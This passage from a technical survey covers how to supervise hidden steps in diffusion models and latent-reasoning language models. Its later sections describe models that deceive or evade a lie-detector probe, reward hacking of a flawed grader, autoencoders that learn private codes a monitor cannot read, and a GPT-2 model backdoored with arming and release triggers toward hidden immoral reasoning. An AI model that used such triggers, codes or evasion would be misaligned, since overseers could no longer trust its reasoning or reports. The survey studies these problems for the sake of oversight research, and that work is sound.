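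Liao and colleagues got a much worse result from predicted images. When they used predicted scores to decide how much credit each step of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 should get, the model reached an aesthetic score of 6.56 on prompts it hadn't trained on, compared with 6.83 for plain DDPO. They attribute the unstable scores to noisy predictions. The two experiments differ in the model, the training algorithm and the way the scores enter the update, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The survey also reports that DenseGRPO, another method that credits flow-model steps with changes in predicted score, reached 0.74 on GenEval, compared with 0.71 for Flow-GRPO. The approach seems to work on recent flow models, and may well depend on how good the predictions are.

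### Immediate gains and later gains

Suppose an image takes three steps. The predicted picture scores 0.20 at the start, then 0.50, 0.45 and finally 0.80.

| Step | Score before | Score after | Immediate gain | Immediate gain plus all later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

The immediate gains add up to 0.60, which is the final score minus the starting score, because the scores in between cancel. Savani and colleagues conclude that maximising the gains is the same as maximising the improvement in the image. This is true of the sum of the gains, but their update credits each step only with its own gain and ignores the step's effect on later ones.

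The second step's immediate gain is negative, so training on that gain alone discourages the step. If the step also gets credit for what follows, its total is the final score minus the predicted score before the step, or 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30. The step can't change that earlier prediction, which acts only as a baseline, so training on these totals has the same objective as training on the final score.

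A different second step might raise the score from 0.50 to 0.60, after which the image ends at 0.65. This step has the larger immediate gain, +0.10 compared with −0.05 for the original step. But the original step has the larger gain when later steps are included, +0.30 compared with +0.15, and it leads to the better picture.

Immediate gains would be enough if the predicted score were the true value of the state. A state that reliably leads to 0.80 would then already score 0.80, not 0.45. Savani and colleagues also cite a proof that short-sighted choices come close to the best result when gains are never negative and shrink as they accumulate. They didn't check these conditions, and the dips in their own example fit poorly with the requirement that gains are never negative.

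Ignoring later gains when crediting a step may not matter much in practice. Savani and colleagues tried giving each step discounted credit for later gains, and it brought no significant improvement.

### What a person can see in the prediction

An early predicted image lets a person check the broad layout, the main objects and the dominant colours. Someone who wanted a red car next to a table could stop the generation if the predicted image showed only a red table. Lettering, hands and surface texture are usually too blurred to check until later steps.

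A picture predicted early in denoising can mislead the person judging it. If the latent is compatible with a dog on the left or a dog on the right, a one-step prediction may show two faint dogs, although no finished image would. Finishing the picture in five steps removes the blur but shows only one possible ending. If the real sampler adds noise at each remaining step, the actual image may turn out differently, even if the sharp picture looks settled. A person may also reject an attempt because of a temporary drop in quality that later steps would have repaired.

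The latent may also determine features of an image before a person can see them. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) found that a scorer for correct lettering gains most of its information in the early, noisy steps of generation. The latent can therefore largely determine whether a sign will be spelled correctly while the predicted picture is still too blurred to read.

These previews are more useful for human approval than anything available for continuous thoughts, because people who object to an image usually object to what it shows. But a preview only shows the predicted result, so it doesn't explain why the model drew one thing instead of another.

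### Training a critic on the noisy latents

Zhang, Da and colleagues use a critic that scores noisy latents directly, without predicted pictures. They build it from a diffusion model, which takes the noise level as an input and has already learned to extract shapes and meaning from latents at every noise level. For training, they take pairs of finished pictures with a human preference, encode both, add the same amount of noise to each, and train the critic to score the preferred one higher.

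This assumes that the preferred picture is still better after noise hides its details. If people chose it for its fine texture and the other picture matched the prompt better, the other may be the better one once the noise is added. In over 70% of the pairs, the preferred picture scored lower on aesthetics or on its match to the prompt. The researchers kept only the 168,539 of 511,840 pairs in which the preferred picture matched the prompt at least as well and wasn't much less attractive. Training the critic on all the pairs gave worse results.

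Their training method, Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), draws four possible next latents from the same current latent. The critic scores all four, and if the best and worst differ enough, the model learns to favour the best over the worst. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with higher scores being better:

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
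| Before training | 20.56 | 0.01 | 42.6 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO (final preference applied to every step) | 20.99 | 0.30 | 43.8 | 240 |
| SPO (picture scorer adapted to steps) | 21.22 | 0.17 | 40.5 | 80 |
| LPO | 21.69 | 0.66 | 48.4 | 23 |

DDPO scored 21.06 on PickScore and 0.08 on ImageReward, in figures that Zhang, Da and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

The noisiest steps mattered most. Training on only the noisiest five of the 20 steps gave a PickScore of 21.54, nearly as good as training on all 20. Training on only the cleanest five gave 20.46, slightly worse than no training. With continuous thoughts, by contrast, critics did much better once an answer was complete. The noisy-latent critic has two advantages. Its starting network could already process unfinished states, and early latents contain the image's layout.

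A critic built from one diffusion model can also evaluate some others. One built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of version 2.1 from 48.6 to 56.0, because both models use the same autoencoder and therefore share a latent space. It lowered the score of Stable Diffusion XL, which has a different autoencoder, from 49.4 to 40.9.

A weakness of this training is that the critic learns from finished pictures with noise added, but during generation the diffusion model's earlier errors may distort its latents. The critic also gives no estimate of how uncertain its scores are at high noise.

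Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, address the second problem by making the critic's training less confident as the noise grows. If the critic gives two latents scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that people prefer the first is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma_t^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. A score difference of 0.5 means near certainty for clean images, 69% at a noise level of 0.5 and 61% at 0.9. So a human preference between two finished pictures no longer forces the critic to make a confident distinction between two latents that are mostly noise. Liu, Yang and colleagues built this critic mainly to score finished images, however, and their comparisons don't show how well it would supervise single steps.

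### Sharing out the final score

CoCA measures how similar each earlier latent was to the finished one and gives more of the final score to the steps where the similarity rose most. It needs no predicted pictures or critic. Suppose the similarity goes from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 over three stages, and the image scores 0.9 points. The rises are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the stages receive 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points. In practice, CoCA averages over groups of five steps because single steps fluctuate too much.

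Liao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four scorers in turn. CoCA beat DDPO on all four and needed fewer scored images to reach a given level, a gain in efficiency they report as 25–100%. On new animal prompts, CoCA scored 7.41 for aesthetics, compared with 6.83 for DDPO and 7.27 for TDPO, which trains a critic for the steps. The benefit was smaller when they added CoCA to DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models. The score used in training rose only from 37.13 to 37.20, though with two scorers in training it rose from 32.47 to 33.84.

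Similarity to the finished image is a rough measure of how good a denoising step was. If an image scores well despite showing a hand with six fingers, the step that drew the sixth finger still gets credit, because it brought the latent closer to the final image. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't causal.

The CoCA paper also argues that the method leaves the training goal unchanged because the shares add up to the final score. But its update gives each step only its own share and the later ones. Leaving out the earlier shares is normally safe, since a step can't affect rewards that came before it. CoCA, however, calculates every share from the finished image, which later steps do affect, so the proof doesn't hold. With equal shares over 50 steps, the first step would get the whole score and the last step a fiftieth of it. Some of CoCA's benefit may come from this emphasis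 on early steps. Fixed schedules that favoured early steps also helped a little, though less than CoCA.

### Branching from a shared latent

Trying several versions of a step from the same latent shows more directly whether the step helped. *TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) splits each latent into three at three consecutive steps, which produces 27 finished images from one starting point. The other steps are deterministic. Each image gets the usual GRPO advantage, and each earlier step gets an average of the advantages of the images that descend from it. This is close to Monte Carlo labelling, with the continuations used to score a step also serving as training data.

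In a smaller tree with two branches at each of two steps, the first branch might lead to images that score 0.9 and 0.7, and the second to images that score 0.3 and 0.1. The advantages of the four images are about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With equal weights, the first step gets +0.95 on the good branch and −0.95 on the bad one. Training favours the step that led to 0.9 more strongly than the one that led to 0.7, but the latter still gets +0.63, even though it was the worse choice from a state with an average of 0.8.

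TreeGRPO weights the branches by their probability under the model. This is questionable because the sampler already draws likely branches more often, so the weighting counts probability twice.

Ding and Ye trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference scorer HPS-v2.1, with these results:

| Method | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetics | Match to prompt (CLIP) | Seconds per training round |
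|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.273 | 0.887 | 5.95 | 0.400 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.356 | 1.367 | 6.31 | 0.377 | 173.5 |
| TreeGRPO | 0.374 | 1.329 | 6.51 | 0.370 | 72.0 |

TreeGRPO did better than the other method on the scorer it trained on, but results on the other scorers were mixed. Each round took less than half the time, mainly because the 27 images share most of their early computation. With both methods, images matched the prompt less well after training than before, as measured by CLIP. Assigning credit more finely didn't prevent this, because the credit came from the same preference score.

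Ding and Ye varied the shape of the tree but didn't test a tree with equal credit for every step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving steps different credit. A smaller tree with eight images per prompt scored 0.327, worse than DanceGRPO, so the number of images matters a lot.

A survey by Liu, He and Li describes G²RPO, a method that isolates a step more neatly by adding randomness only at that step and keeping all the others deterministic. If attempts start from the same noise, any difference between the finished images must come from that step.

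### Different scorers at different steps

Developers often train on several scorers at once, with a fixed weight for each. ReCAST keeps each scorer's total weight but moves it to the steps where that scorer is most informative. To find these steps, Chen and colleagues take good images from a stronger generator, add noise up to a given level, and have the model in training finish each one 16 times. If the finished images still score well, the noisy latent had kept the qualities the scorer measures.

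In the version they use, a scorer's gain at a step is

$$\Delta D_t=\log \bar r_{t-1}-\log \bar r_t$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average score after restarting from noise level $t$. If restarts average 0.4 from one level and 0.6 from the next cleaner level, the gain is $\log 1.5\approx 0.41$. Scorers for lettering and for GenEval's object checks had most of their gains at the noisy end, while several general preference scorers had fairly even gains.

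ReCAST then adjusts the weights so that they add up to the same total at every step. With two equally important scorers and two stages, a lettering scorer might get a weight of 0.35 early and 0.15 late, and an aesthetic scorer the reverse. The scorers still evaluate only finished images, and the weights are the same for every attempt. ReCAST can therefore give lettering more weight at the steps where it matters, but it can't identify which attempt went wrong at those steps.

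Chen and colleagues compared ReCAST with fixed weights in 15 matched pairs of runs for each of two tasks. On lettering, the average combined training score was 2.920 with ReCAST and 2.867 with fixed weights, and ReCAST won 11 pairs. On GenEval, the methods were nearly tied, at 2.878 and 2.881. ReCAST averaged higher on both tasks under four scorers not used in training, but on GenEval it won only nine or ten of the 15 pairs under each scorer, which isn't far from chance.

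### Half-finished text

Diffusion also works for text. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a word for every blank at once, and fills in the few it is most confident about. It then uses these new words to predict the remaining blanks again. An intermediate state is a text with gaps, such as "12 + 5 = __, __ − 2 = __", so a person can read part of it. But the model can fill the blanks in any order, and the final answer may appear before the working that should lead to it.

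At each step the model makes predictions for many blanks that it doesn't yet fill. Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, use these predictions to estimate how much each step helped. After the text is finished, they look up the probability that the model had given to its eventual words. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of blanks still open after a step, the step's progress is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\big[\log p_{\text{after}}(x_i)-\log p_{\text{before}}(x_i)\big]$$

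where $x_i$ is the word that eventually fills blank $i$. In the problem about Ana's pens, suppose the only open blank is the answer, which the model eventually fills with 15. If writing "17 − 2" raises the probability of 15 from 10% to 60%, the progress is $\log 6\approx 1.79$.

The method compares this number with the same step in other attempts and uses it to adjust the usual GRPO advantage of the words that the step filled in. The adjustment is at most about 21% in either direction, so it never changes the advantage's sign. The number measures the model's confidence in its own words, whether or not they are correct. If the model had wrongly settled on 17 as its answer, a step that made 17 more likely would count as progress, and because the final reward was low, that step would be penalized more.

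Monsefi and colleagues added these progress scores to three existing training methods for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. This improved 33 of 36 results on mathematics and programming, usually by a few percentage points or less. With Diffu-GRPO and 256-token answers, for example, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K and from 37.1% to 37.5% on MATH. Adding the scores increased training time by at most about 3%.

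The most striking result was on Sudoku, where the share of empty cells that the model filled correctly rose from 34.6% to 70.9% with the wd1 method and the longest outputs. With Diffu-GRPO and the shortest outputs, it rose only from 25.9% to 26.8%. Sudoku cells constrain one another tightly, so a good early entry can settle many others. Monsefi and colleagues think this is why step credit helps so much there. But it is surprising that such small adjustments doubled the score for one method and barely changed it for another. Part of the larger gain may come from instability in wd1's training.

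The full DACA-GRPO method also changes how training estimates the probability of a finished text. The standard estimate blanks out the whole text and predicts each word separately, which ignores how the words depend on one another. DACA-GRPO adds a second estimate that blanks out a quarter of the text at a time, so the model can use the other three quarters, and averages the two. Together with the progress scores, this raised Diffu-GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K to 81.6%. Monsefi and colleagues left this change out for Sudoku because seeing three quarters of the grid makes the remaining cells too easy to predict, and the model then fails when it has to start from an empty grid.

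## Can hidden steps be supervised by tying them to text?

Tying hidden steps to text can improve training, but the text is weak evidence of what a hidden step does. A supervisor can turn a state into text and grade the text, or train the state so that a decoder can recover a written step from it. Both approaches have raised accuracy on school arithmetic. But even when the decoded step is correct, the model may not use it to reach its answer.

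### Grading the text from each pass

Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, graded the passes of the looped model Huginn. Huginn attempted each problem eight times, with eight passes per attempt, and Ren decoded the state after each pass into text. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, then scored each text separately for the quality of its reasoning and for progress since the previous pass.

A single state gives probabilities only for the next word, so writing a whole passage takes further computation. The passage is therefore probably closer to what Huginn would write if it stopped at that pass than to a translation of the pass itself.

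The reward for an attempt is

$$R=0.7\,C+0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8}0.99^{\,k-1}\,\frac{q_k+p_k}{2}$$

where $C$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the quality and progress scores for pass $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ren describes this weighting as dominated by the outcome, but the pass scores can add up to about 2.3, compared with 0.7 for a correct answer.

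GRPO then turns this total into one advantage for the whole attempt, so LSRL scores every pass but doesn't assign credit to each one separately.

Ren trained on only 500 GSM8K problems, with these results in percent:

| Huginn version | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8 | 13.49 | 5.61 | 24.07 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 8 | 14.54 | 6.32 | 24.62 |
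| LSRL | 8 | 17.76 | 6.94 | 26.13 |
| Before this training | 32 | 24.87 | 11.24 | 27.97 |

LSRL gained 4.27 points on GSM8K and 2.06 on MathQA, a set of multi-step arithmetic questions. Training with the final-answer reward alone gained about one point on GSM8K, so grading the passes added 3.2 points, or about 42 of the 1,319 test problems. LSRL closed a little over a third of the gap to the 32-pass model on GSM8K. With four passes, training raised the score only from 8.36% to 8.59%, possibly because the early passes contained too little reasoning to grade.

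### Did the grader judge reasoning or the answer?

The progress score sounds like a judgement of reasoning, and Ren describes it as rewarding steps such as applying an operation correctly. But the grader's instructions include the correct answer and tell it to extract a final number from each passage. After the first pass, the progress score depends mainly on whether that number is correct:

| Previous pass | This pass | Progress score |
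|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.7–2.0 |
| Right | Right | 1.1–1.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.7–1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.0–0.3 |

In the problem about Ana's pens, the correct answer is 15. If the second pass produces the correct step "12 + 5 = 17", its progress score can't be higher than 1.2, because 17 is not the final answer. A muddled passage that happens to end in 15 gets at least 1.7. Wrong numbers fall into the same range whether they are close to 15 or far from it, so the rule doesn't directly measure closeness either.

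The quality score gives the grader more freedom to judge the reasoning, but the grader has already seen the answer when it assigns this score. Ren also found that the grader sometimes overrated arithmetic with mismatched units. In one problem, a man makes 750 planks and sells tables that need 15 planks each. At the third pass, the trained model multiplied the price of a table by the number of planks and got a profit of $222,000 instead of $12,000.

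LSRL's gain could therefore come partly from telling the model eight times, instead of once, whether its answer was right. A version that checked only the answer at each pass would test this, but Ren didn't include one. The results support using decoded passes to give a model more feedback, but they don't show that grading the reasoning helped.

### Training a vector to hold a written step

SIM-CoT works in the other direction, training each hidden step to contain a particular written step. Wei, Liu and colleagues developed it in *SIM-CoT* (2025) after Coconut's training became unstable with more hidden steps. With five hidden steps, one run's accuracy fell to 12.5%. The average distance between its vectors was 4.21, compared with 28.34 in a successful run, so the vectors had become nearly identical. The vectors also decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no information about whether to add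 or subtract.

SIM-CoT adds a second language model, the decoder, during training. The decoder sees hidden step $z_k$, but not the question, and has to write the matching step of a known solution. For Ana's pens, it should write "3 × 4 = 12" from the first hidden step and "12 + 5 = 17" from the second. The added training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{step}}=-\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\,y_{k,<t})$$

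where $y_{k,t}$ is word $t$ of written step $k$. If the decoder gives "12" a low probability, the gradient flows back through the decoder and changes the hidden step to make "12" easier to recover. The decoder isn't needed once training ends, so SIM-CoT adds no computation when the model answers questions.

These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| Model | Hidden reasoning method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
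|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 1B | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

The benefit is large for Coconut and smaller for CODI, which already learns from a full written solution. It also depends on the decoder's size. With CODI on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but 3- and 8-billion-parameter decoders lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the larger decoders represent information in ways incompatible with the smaller model.

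Researchers can keep the decoder after training and use it to inspect the model. For a problem about 120 watermelons, it decoded the hidden steps as "0.3 × 120 = 36", "120 − 36 = 84", "¾ × 84 = 63" and "84 − 63 = 21", which is the correct solution. Wei and colleagues presented such readings as case studies and didn't test whether changing the decoded steps would change the answers.

### Predicting later steps and preserving the current one

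*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use written steps to supervise hidden reasoning. Trajectory supervision trains the vectors produced so far to predict the steps that come next, as Coconut's stages do. Space supervision trains each vector to preserve the content of its own step, as SIM-CoT does.

They first trained GPT-2 to produce six vectors with only the final answer as a guide, and found two failures. One was weakening gradients. The gradient at vector $t$,

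$$G(t)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_t}\right\rVert_2$$

measures how strongly the answer's error $\mathcal L$ pushes that vector to change. It was largest at the first vector and much weaker at the other five, so training had little influence on most of the chain.

The other failure was that, as training continued, the vectors drifted away from the region occupied by the word vectors of written solutions. The final-answer reward did not penalize this drift.

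Chen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of supervision in different ways. They also compared two forms of space supervision, one that reconstructs the step's text with a decoder and one that moves the vector towards the average of the step's word vectors.

| GPT-2 training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, no vectors | 18.7 |
| Vectors, final answer only | 18.3 |
| Final answer and matching average word vectors | 13.1 |
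| Final answer and reconstructing text | 18.2 |
| Trajectory supervision | 31.2 |
| Trajectory and matching average word vectors | 23.2 |
| Trajectory and reconstructing text, one vector per step | 34.9 |
| Trajectory and reconstructing text, two vectors per step | 39.1 |
| Written reasoning | 43.1 |

Trajectory supervision helped most, and reconstruction helped only when combined with it. Part of the gain came from clearing the optimiser's memory of earlier updates at each new stage. Without this reset, accuracy with trajectory supervision was 24.7%.

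Matching average word vectors worsened performance in both settings. An average loses word order, so "17 − 2" and "2 − 17" have the same target. But a model given the correct averages directly still reached 41.2%. The targets therefore contained most of the useful information, and the larger problem was probably that the model couldn't produce them accurately enough. Drift also seems less important in itself, because keeping vectors close to words didn't make them useful.

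Chen and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to recover written steps from each finished model's vectors. Models whose steps were easier to recover were generally more accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the amount of information the vectors preserve about the written steps sets an upper limit on accuracy. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the same training can make steps easier to recover and improve accuracy without one causing the other.

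In their test on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, trajectory supervision reached 97.4%, compared with 78.6% for training on answers alone. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained single models that could answer these problems with or without hidden steps, and Coconut's accuracy was the same either way. As with the ProsQA puzzles, the benefit may come from the training rather than the hidden steps.

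### Adding a link back from text

CoLT extends the use of written steps to questions about images. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer after only three hidden vectors, using three extra training signals:

- Forward: a small decoder has to write the next reasoning step from the current vector.
- Backward: the decoder reads an earlier written step, and its internal state should point in the same direction as the model's vector.
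- Internal: a small network has to predict the next vector from the current one.

On four sets of image questions, the model averaged 63.6% without these signals and 74.8% with all three. The forward signal alone gave 68.0%, the backward signal 69.3% and the internal signal 65.8%. Across the eight sets in the main comparison, CoLT averaged 79.1%, compared with 74.0% for SIM-CoT and 75.7% for written reasoning.

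The backward result is hard to explain from the published equation. As printed, the equation blocks the gradient from reaching the model's vector, so the backward signal could train only the decoder, which Hu and colleagues discard afterwards. Used alone, the backward signal shouldn't change the main model, yet accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The code probably differs from the equation, so it is unclear what this part of the experiment tested.

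Hu and colleagues also decoded the vectors for two image problems and got sensible accounts of the solutions. Two examples are too few to show how often decoding produces sensible accounts, and again nobody tested whether the answers depended on the vectors' contents.

### A correct line that the answer ignores

Suppose Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones. A decoder translates a hidden step into "7 − 2 = 5", and the model correctly answers 13. A grader would approve the decoded line, and SIM-CoT's training would reward the model for making that line easy to recover from the hidden step.

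We can replace this hidden step with one from a version in which Alice starts with 13 red balls, which decodes to "13 − 2 = 11". If the model adds the blue balls to the number in this step, it should answer 11 + 8 = 19. If it still answers 13, it may not have used the 5 in the original step, just as a model might not use a correct partial sum in the problem about Ana's pens.

The replacement has to include everything the model could use from that step. A language model's layers store keys and values at each position, which later positions use to look up information. If the original 5 remains in the stored values, the answer can stay at 13 even though the model used the 5.

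Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, used problems like this one to test which internal values must change for the answer to change. In their main GPT-2 model trained with CODI, copying only the current hidden vector had little effect. Copying the stored values from the last position made the model favour the new answer in 20% of cases, and copying them from the last three or more positions did so in at least 98%. A decoder that reads only one vector may therefore miss much of what the answer depends on.

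Llama models with 8 billion parameters gave quite different results. On the arithmetic problems, copying the keys and values of the hidden steps never produced the new answer, but copying those of the question always did. Erasing the hidden steps also left the answer intact. A correct line decoded from these steps would have the same problem as Alice's unused 5.

Training hidden steps to match text doesn't necessarily make a model rely on them. Ding and colleagues made their own GPT-2 model in the style of SIM-CoT and replaced the values stored in its later layers with values from another problem. The original answer still ranked first among the candidates in 61% of cases, compared with 21% for the main CODI model. The SIM-CoT-style model could apparently often reach the answer without the values that were replaced.

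The same training method can produce models that work differently. Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI models, and copying the hidden steps' keys and values produced the new answer in only 21% to 43% of cases. A supervisor would therefore have to test each trained model separately.

### Checks on decoded solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in the vectors of Coconut and CODI. They took the ten most likely words for each vector and searched them for the numbers of a known solution, in an order that the solution allows. When they also allowed numbers from the question, they found a correct solution for 65–93% of right answers, depending on the model. Solutions from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so the matches weren't mostly chance.

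However, they also found a correct solution in the vectors behind 24–36% of wrong answers. These vectors usually contained an incorrect solution more strongly. A supervisor who looked only for correct working could approve them even though the model then answered incorrectly.

They also developed a check that doesn't need a known solution. It proposes a calculation that each vector might hold, changes a number in the question, and tests whether the decoded result changes to match. For example, if the question is about 3 boxes of 4 pens and a vector seems to hold "3 × 4 = 12", changing the 4 to 6 should change the decoded number to 18.

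For Coconut on GPT-2, every proposed step passed all three such tests for 67% of right answers, and at least one for 93%. The method verified far fewer solutions behind wrong answers. It is more useful than decoding alone, because a vector that merely resembled the right number would often fail the tests. But the tests show only that the vector depends on the question, and leave open whether the answer depends on the vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the solutions they recover.

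### General tools for putting activations into words

Other researchers have trained language models to describe a network's activations, its internal numbers, without a written solution to match. The models in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Their training combined question-and-answer data, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around an activation. They could also answer kinds of questions quite different from those in training.

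A supervisor could ask an activation oracle which partial result a model has reached. If the problem involves 3 boxes of 4 pens and the oracle correctly answers 12, that wouldn't prove that the model had calculated it. The oracle is itself a language model, so it could recover "3 boxes of 4 pens" from the activation and do the multiplication. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the original conversation data and the text-prediction task, and proposes better conversations and activations from several layers and positions. Richer input should give an oracle more information, but the oracle could still do the calculation itself.

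Natural language autoencoders can be checked more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the description must have carried much of its information. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Anthropic has also used the method in pre-release safety tests of its Claude models.

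A false description can still allow good reconstruction, because the two models can develop a private code. "This text is about dogs" could stand for a baking recipe if the second model learns to rebuild the recipe's activation from it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by starting training with implausible descriptions. Reconstruction became nearly as accurate as with a plausible start, although 99.3% of the statements in the descriptions were still implausible. Even with a plausible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

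The researchers judged whether the descriptions were plausible, not whether they were true, because nobody knows the full content of an activation. Their results may not hold for larger systems, but they show that a reconstruction score alone can't validate a description. A supervisor would also need to change the activation as the description suggests and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

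### What matching written steps costs

Hidden reasoning is attractive partly because it is fast, and text-based training can preserve that speed. SIM-CoT on GPT-2 used 12.2 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 27.6 for written reasoning. On one set of image questions, CoLT generated its answers in 0.32 seconds, compared with 7.24 seconds for written reasoning. The decoding and grading take extra computation only during training.

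Hidden reasoning shortens the chain less if the vectors have to preserve every detail of the text. Chen and colleagues got better results with two vectors per step than with one. When they used a vector for every word, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but didn't exceed it, and the chain was as long as the text it replaced. They argue that imitation limits hidden reasoning to the quality of the written solutions. SIM-CoT slightly outperformed written reasoning on GPT-2, which suggests that this limit isn't strict, but the larger models in that experiment stayed below it.

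Training every vector to match one written solution may also penalise other valid methods. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched Coconut's vectors on GPT-2 for the standard solution, without allowing numbers from the question, and found it for 54% of correct answers. Allowing other correct solutions raised this to 65%.

Many tasks have no written steps to match. SIM-CoT trained on about 385,000 arithmetic examples with solutions written as short equations, and CoLT used a large collection of annotated reasoning about images. LSRL doesn't need written steps, but its grader still needs the correct final answer and must be able to judge the decoded text. If a model finds a method no one has written down, SIM-CoT and CoLT have no steps to train it on, and LSRL's grader may give a low quality score to a sound method it doesn't recognise.

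## Can probes judge how a model reasons, and should they be used in training?

A probe is a small classifier that detects one named property in a model's activations. A supervisor can use one to check, for example, whether a model is about to deceive someone, even without written steps to compare with its hidden state. Probes have detected dishonest answers, false claims and, in one small test model, possible traces of immoral reasoning in continuous thoughts. Using them in training has had mixed results. In one experiment, training with an accurate lie detector produced a mostly honest model, while training with a weaker one produced a model that lied more than 90% of the time.

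### How to build a probe

The lie detector in that experiment is a typical probe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built it for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first had to choose a property to detect, and they chose a narrow form of deception in which a response directly contradicts information given earlier in the conversation.

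Cundy and Gleave's labelled dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. To build the detector, they used 5% of the dataset, running the model on each answer and recording its middle-layer activations at the last token.

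They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the activations $z$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{deceptive}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $z$, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1, and $b$ is −1. The sum is 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 92%. Fitting adjusts the weights until deceptive answers get high probabilities and truthful ones get low ones.

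The probe also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 91% of lies at a threshold set for 1% false alarms, and about 68% at one set for 0.1%. They chose thresholds using only about 300 examples, which is too few to measure a 0.1% rate. Even with no false alarms in 300 truthful answers, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

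Finally, the probe needs testing on new kinds of cases, because it may have learned a feature that only correlates with the property in the training data. Cundy and Gleave's detector worked well on unfamiliar examples but depended partly on how an answer was worded.

### A standard other than success

A step critic can have the same form as a probe. For example, the classifiers that predict correct answers from Huginn's states differ from a lie detector mainly in their labels. A step critic is trained on labels that record success, while a probe can be trained on any distinction people can make in enough cases, including whether they approve of what the model is doing.

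This could help with the flawed grader, where exploiting the flaw earned 0.35 more on average than doing the job honestly. Suppose a probe detects 90% of exploiting attempts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A penalty of $P$ for each alarm then costs the exploit $0.90P$ on average and the honest route $0.01P$. The honest route comes out ahead if

$$0.90P-0.01P>0.35,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P>0.39$$

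A success critic can't provide this penalty, because it correctly predicts that the exploit will succeed.

However, a probe reflects what people approve of only as well as its labels do. Someone who reads a written plan may object to a problem that nobody had anticipated. A probe for deception can't detect carelessness, and its score comes without a reason that a person could examine.

### Immoral reasoning in continuous thoughts

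Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried probes on a model that reasons in continuous thoughts. He started with 12,000 short stories about everyday moral choices. In one, Jack can either repay the $10,000 a friend lent him to start a business or say that he gave the money to charity as a form of repayment. For every story, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of self-interested reasoning.

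Ramjee trained GPT-2 on these steps with Coconut's staged method, replacing each step with two vectors. He also added two artificial markers to some prompts. An arming trigger went with immoral reasoning but a moral action. A release trigger had no effect by itself, but in combination with the arming trigger it went with an immoral action. After training, the model behaved as intended:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training text | Action in the training text | Moral actions in tests |
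|---|---|---|---|
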